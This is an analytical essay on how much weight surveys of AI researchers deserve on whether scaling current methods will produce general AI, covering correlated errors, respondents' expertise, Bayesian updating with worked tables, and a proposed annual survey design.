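A survey can measure researchers' opinions almost perfectly and still provide little evidence about whether scaling will produce general AI, because many researchers could be wrong for the same reason. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and try the same new models, so if one of them overlooks something important about large models, the others may well overlook it too.

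Statisticians have a simple way to describe the effect. Suppose that each of n respondents makes an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely errors are spread), and that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If r is 0, this becomes σ²/n, the usual result for independent answers. Comparing the two expressions shows that n correlated answers carry as much information as

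n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 475 respondents and r = 0.1, that is 475 ÷ 48.4, or about 10.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Independent answers that 475 respondents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 475 |
| 0.01 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

Surveying more people hardly helps when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is r = 0.1, the answers of 10,000 people are worth about 10 independent answers, and that number can't exceed 1/r however many people respond. Adding people whose errors have different causes would be more useful than adding more people of the same kind.

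Nobody knows the value of r for opinions on scaling, because estimating it would require many similar questions with known answers. It is unlikely to be close to zero, because both kinds of forecasters in FRI's tournament repeatedly underestimated how well language models would do on tests. But the 2022 survey of language researchers offers some evidence against simple herding. Its respondents greatly overestimated support for the scaling statement, so most of those who rejected it can't have been copying what they believed to be an overwhelming majority, though they could still have shared blind spots.

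The difference between 475 opinions and ten is enormous when a reader treats the majority as evidence. Suppose a researcher is only slightly better than a coin at judging whether scaling is enough, and is right 55% of the time. If all 475 respondents answered AAAI's question independently, 361 doubters against 114 others would favour insufficiency by

(0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(361 − 114)

which is about 3 × 10^21 to one. No sensible person should be that certain of anything because of a questionnaire. If the same answers are worth ten independent ones, of which 7.6 are doubters and 2.4 are not, the exponent falls from 247 to 5.2 and the odds fall to about 2.8 to one. (Fractions of a vote are only a rough device, but the order of magnitude is right.)

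### What kind of expert?

The 55% figure was invented, and the real one depends on whether respondents have the relevant knowledge and skills. Judging whether scaling is enough takes some understanding of how large models change as they grow, some view of what general intelligence requires, and some skill at forecasting. Someone can publish at a leading AI conference without any of these, for example by working on scheduling algorithms or proving that a learning method converges. Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting.

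*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* shows how uneven AI researchers' knowledge can be. This 2025 survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and about 10% took part. Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts. All of them knew something about machine-learning algorithms, but 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard theory of fitting a model by reducing its errors on training data. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running.

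People who knew less about instrumental convergence were somewhat more likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity could also be a result of the opinion rather than a cause, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about how it might go wrong. Each participant also read a short passage, usually one warning about advanced technology, and hardly anyone's views changed.

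None of the eight concepts in the survey concerned scaling. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers can be unfamiliar with well-known ideas outside their speciality, but it doesn't show whether they know how loss falls as compute increases. In a future survey, researchers could ask about this. They could also ask whether respondents have ever worked on training a large model, and compare the answers of those who have with the rest.

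In the same survey, 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The remaining 73% includes neutral answers as well as disagreement. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 2.40 among academics, 2.29 in industry and 3.57 among AI safety researchers.

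The last figure shows how hard it is to decide whose expertise counts. Safety researchers spend more time than most thinking about very advanced AI, which might make their confidence in existing methods worth more. But people who expect AGI soon from existing methods have a strong reason to go into safety research. The safety researchers surveyed also knew slightly less about the standard machine-learning concepts than the other respondents did, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The groups are also small. The published percentages fit about 86 people who named their job, of whom 14 worked in industry and eight in AI safety.

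### Deferring to the majority

Readers who don't work in AI have good reasons to take the majority view seriously. AI researchers know the technology and have watched methods succeed and fail. In FRI's tournament, the specialists were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters were. A survey also gives a better picture of the field than statements from a few famous people with companies to promote. AI Impacts argues that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

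These surveys call for caution mainly because researchers get no practice or feedback on this kind of judgement, as Armstrong and Sotala pointed out about forecasts of human-level AI. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most people who fill in such surveys analyse the risks carefully, and they don't have to give reasons for their predictions. Opinions researchers form in a minute or two deserve less deference than their opinions about a paper they have reviewed. Researchers have also tended to underestimate AI recently.

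How much a reader should defer to the respondents also depends on what she already knows. Someone who has spent years training large models has much of the evidence the respondents had, and perhaps more, so their answers should change her mind only a little. A reader whose opinion comes from news stories about sceptical researchers has already taken some of the survey's content into account, and if she adjusts her opinion again she will count some of the same doubts twice.

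### A worked example

You can use these considerations and Bayes' rule to calculate how much a survey like AAAI's should change your mind. This requires estimating how likely the survey would be to find such a large majority of doubters if scaling is insufficient, and how likely if scaling is sufficient.

Suppose a reader puts the first at 0.9. She puts the second at 0.6, which may seem high, but she thinks a mostly academic sample answering a question about "scaling up" could easily produce a majority of doubters even if they were wrong. If she began with a 50% probability that scaling is insufficient, her new probability is

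(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

or 60%. The survey has moved her ten points. Only the ratio of the two estimates matters, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The table shows the result for other estimates and other starting points.

| Chance of such a majority if scaling is insufficient | Chance if scaling is sufficient | Ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
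| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 69% | 90% | 97% |

A ratio between about 1.1 and 3 seems reasonable. The bottom row is for someone who thinks that researchers as a group would hardly ever be wrong about this, which is difficult to defend because they have no track record on the question. The top row is for someone who thinks that they would doubt scaling whatever the truth was, which is too cynical, because many of them have praised large models when the results were good. The calculation with ten independent answers gave 2.8, but it didn't allow for unrepresentative respondents or ambiguous wording, so values in the lower half of the range are easier to justify.

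The right ratio also depends on which claim the reader has in mind. AAAI's wording is closest to (a), that more compute and data alone will suffice. Most of the 76% who expressed doubt could be researchers who reject (a) but accept (b), which adds incremental improvements. The chance of seeing 76% doubters might therefore still be 0.8 if (b) is true, and a reader who began 50% confident that (b) is false should end up only about 53% confident. The survey can justify a noticeable change of mind about (a) but almost none about (b), which is what laboratories are actually doing.

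The survey would have changed the reader's mind more if it had not found a large majority of doubters. She originally put the chance of that result at 0.1 if scaling is insufficient and 0.4 if it is sufficient, so it would have lowered her probability of insufficiency from 50% to 20%. Because she already expected researchers to be sceptical, she learns fairly little from the finding that they are.

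Further surveys add less evidence than the first. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 again for each new majority of doubters would be wrong, because whatever misled AAAI's respondents, if anything did, probably misled the others too. After seeing one such majority, the reader should expect the next survey to find one whether or not scaling is enough. If she now puts the chance of that at 0.95 when scaling is not enough and 0.9 when it is, a second majority raises her probability that scaling is not enough only from 60% to 61%.

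### A question worth asking every year

A better survey would change readers' views more, in whichever direction its results pointed. The wording below is one way to ask whether scaling current approaches would be enough to produce general AI, without the ambiguities of the existing surveys.

A survey could define AGI as an AI system that can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every occupation as well as an experienced professional, without human help and at no greater cost. It could define current methods as the following, as developers used them on 1 January 2027: transformer-based neural networks; training on text, images, sound and video, including AI-generated material; further training on human examples and ratings; reinforcement learning on tasks with results that a computer or a person can check; letting a model reason at length, try several solutions or work with copies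 of itself; and giving a model tools, such as web search, a programming environment and written notes. The first question would ask for the probability of each of five outcomes by 31 December 2040, with answers adding up to 100%: (a) AGI exists, and its developers used only current methods with more compute, more data and larger models; (b) AGI exists, and its developers also used incremental improvements, but no new method as important as the transformer was in 2017; (c) AGI exists and relies mainly on deep learning, but its developers used at least one new method of that importance; (d) AGI exists and relies mainly on something other than deep learning; or (e) AGI does not exist. The second question would ask how likely it is that current methods would be enough to build AGI, first alone and then with incremental improvements, if developers had unlimited compute and as much data as they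 could collect or generate.

The two questions separate whether current methods can produce general AI from when they might do so. The language-model researcher who accepts (b) but expects slow progress might give 30% to (b) and 55% to (e) in the first question, then say in the second that current methods with incremental improvements have an 80% chance of being enough. If a survey asked only the first question, readers could wrongly conclude that she doubts current methods will be enough.

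A panel of judges could score the first question in 2041, although they would have to decide whether a given method was as important as the transformer. They would also be scoring the methods developers used, and a laboratory might build AGI with a major new method when an older one would have been enough. Nobody could score the second question unless scaling succeeded, but it comes closer to what people usually want to know.

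Respondents should give a probability for each possible reason behind the "unlikely" and "very unlikely" answers in the AAAI survey. The survey team should vary the wording at random and could have half the sample answer the second question first. Sarma and colleagues want to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, so the team should also ask each respondent for the main reason behind their largest probability.

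The team should draw separate random samples from frontier laboratories, other companies, universities, and government or non-profit institutes. With 250 replies from each, the margin of error for any one group would be about 6 percentage points. Lists of conference authors would miss many people at the frontier laboratories, so those laboratories would have to let the team contact their staff. The team should publish each group's response rate and results.

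Larger payments would help to reduce non-response bias and to measure it. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering each of them $100, instead of writing to everyone. AI Impacts has considered paying some respondents much more than its usual $50. If more people replied in the higher-paid group and their answers differed from those of the $50 group, the team would learn something about the opinions of people who normally ignore surveys.

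Each year the team should survey the same people again, plus a new random sample, to distinguish changes of mind from changes in who works in AI. The list of methods should stay as it was in January 2027, even when it looks dated, though half of the respondents could judge an updated list instead.
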